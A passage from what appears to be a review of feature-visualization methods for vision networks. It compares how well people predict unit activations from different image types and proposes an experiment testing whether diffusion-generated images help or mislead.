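| Method | Class units | Inner units |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency search (Olah and colleagues' method) | 90.5% | 87.3% |
| MACO | 92.9% | 88.9% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | Not applicable |
| VITAL | 100% | 95.2% |

The ranking matches the ratings from the larger study, which is some evidence that pictures people find clear can also help them predict. But the differences are small. The percentages are consistent with each person answering one question per method about class units and three about inner units. If so, VITAL's lead over MACO is three answers out of 42 for class units and eight out of 126 for inner units.

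The high scores are also hard to interpret, because Görgün and colleagues report no group that worked without pictures. People using the frequency search answered correctly about 87% of the time for inner units in their study, but only 67% or 68% of the time in the 2021 study. ResNet50's units may be easier to understand than Inception-V1's, or the trials may have been easier, as they were in the pilot where people scored 83% with no help.

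### What a generator might change

These four prediction studies all used pictures made without a generator. Augustin and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues used diffusion models but asked for ratings rather than predictions. Casper and colleagues included pictures made with BigGAN in their tests with planted triggers, but people had to name the trigger, not predict an activation. The studies therefore give only indirect evidence about generators, and that evidence is mixed.

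There are good reasons to think that more realistic images would help people predict a unit's responses. People predict responses to photographs better from example photographs than from optimized images, and generated images look much more like photographs. People also have to be able to make out what an image shows before they can learn from it. On newer networks, the older method's images didn't significantly help people, but MACO's more natural images did. Images from a diffusion model look much more natural still.

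The same evidence can also be used to argue against generated images. Natural exemplars are fully realistic, yet they lost their advantage when people had to say which part of a photograph mattered. A generator tends to reproduce the things that usually appear alongside the feature in photographs. These may mislead people more in a synthesized image, because people expect a photograph to contain irrelevant scenery but may assume that everything in a synthesized image is there for a reason. Natural images also made people quicker and more confident when they were right. If generated images have the same effect when people are wrong, people will be more confident in their mistakes.

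Realistic generated pictures should help people choose between two photographs nearly as well as natural exemplars do. When people compare parts of one photograph, there is much less reason to expect generated pictures to work better than those found by a search without a generator, except in networks where that search produces uninterpretable pictures.

An experiment could test both expectations on the same units. It would use photographs in which the cause of a unit's activation is separate from what usually appears with it, such as a striped animal and the grass behind it. Repainting each in turn and measuring the activation would show which one activates the unit. Each suitable photograph would then provide a conflict pair, with one version missing the cause and the other missing what usually appears with it. Using the same tool to repaint both versions would keep traces of the repainting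 from giving away the answer. Ordinary pairs, with one strongly and one weakly activating photograph, would repeat the 2020 task.

Five groups of people would see different reference images for the same units:

- none;
- images from a search without a generator;
- natural exemplars;
- images from a diffusion model guided by the unit;
- images from the same diffusion model without the unit's guidance, using captions of the natural exemplars as prompts.

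The optimized and guided images should activate the unit about as strongly as the exemplars do. Each group would also need about 1,430 independent answers to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 62% and 67%, and answers from the same person or about the same unit are not fully independent. The 2021 study had 900 answers from online workers in each condition.

If realism mainly makes pictures easier to read, the group with guided diffusion images should beat the group with images from the generator-free search on both kinds of pair. If the generator adds context that people mistake for the cause of the unit's response, the diffusion group should do better than the search group on ordinary pairs but worse on conflict pairs, where it might even do worse than the group with no pictures. Confidence ratings on the conflict pairs would show whether people notice they are unsure.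 If the unguided images work as well as the guided ones on both kinds of pair, people are learning about the unit from the captions and the typical scenes the generator produces, and the guidance adds nothing they can use.
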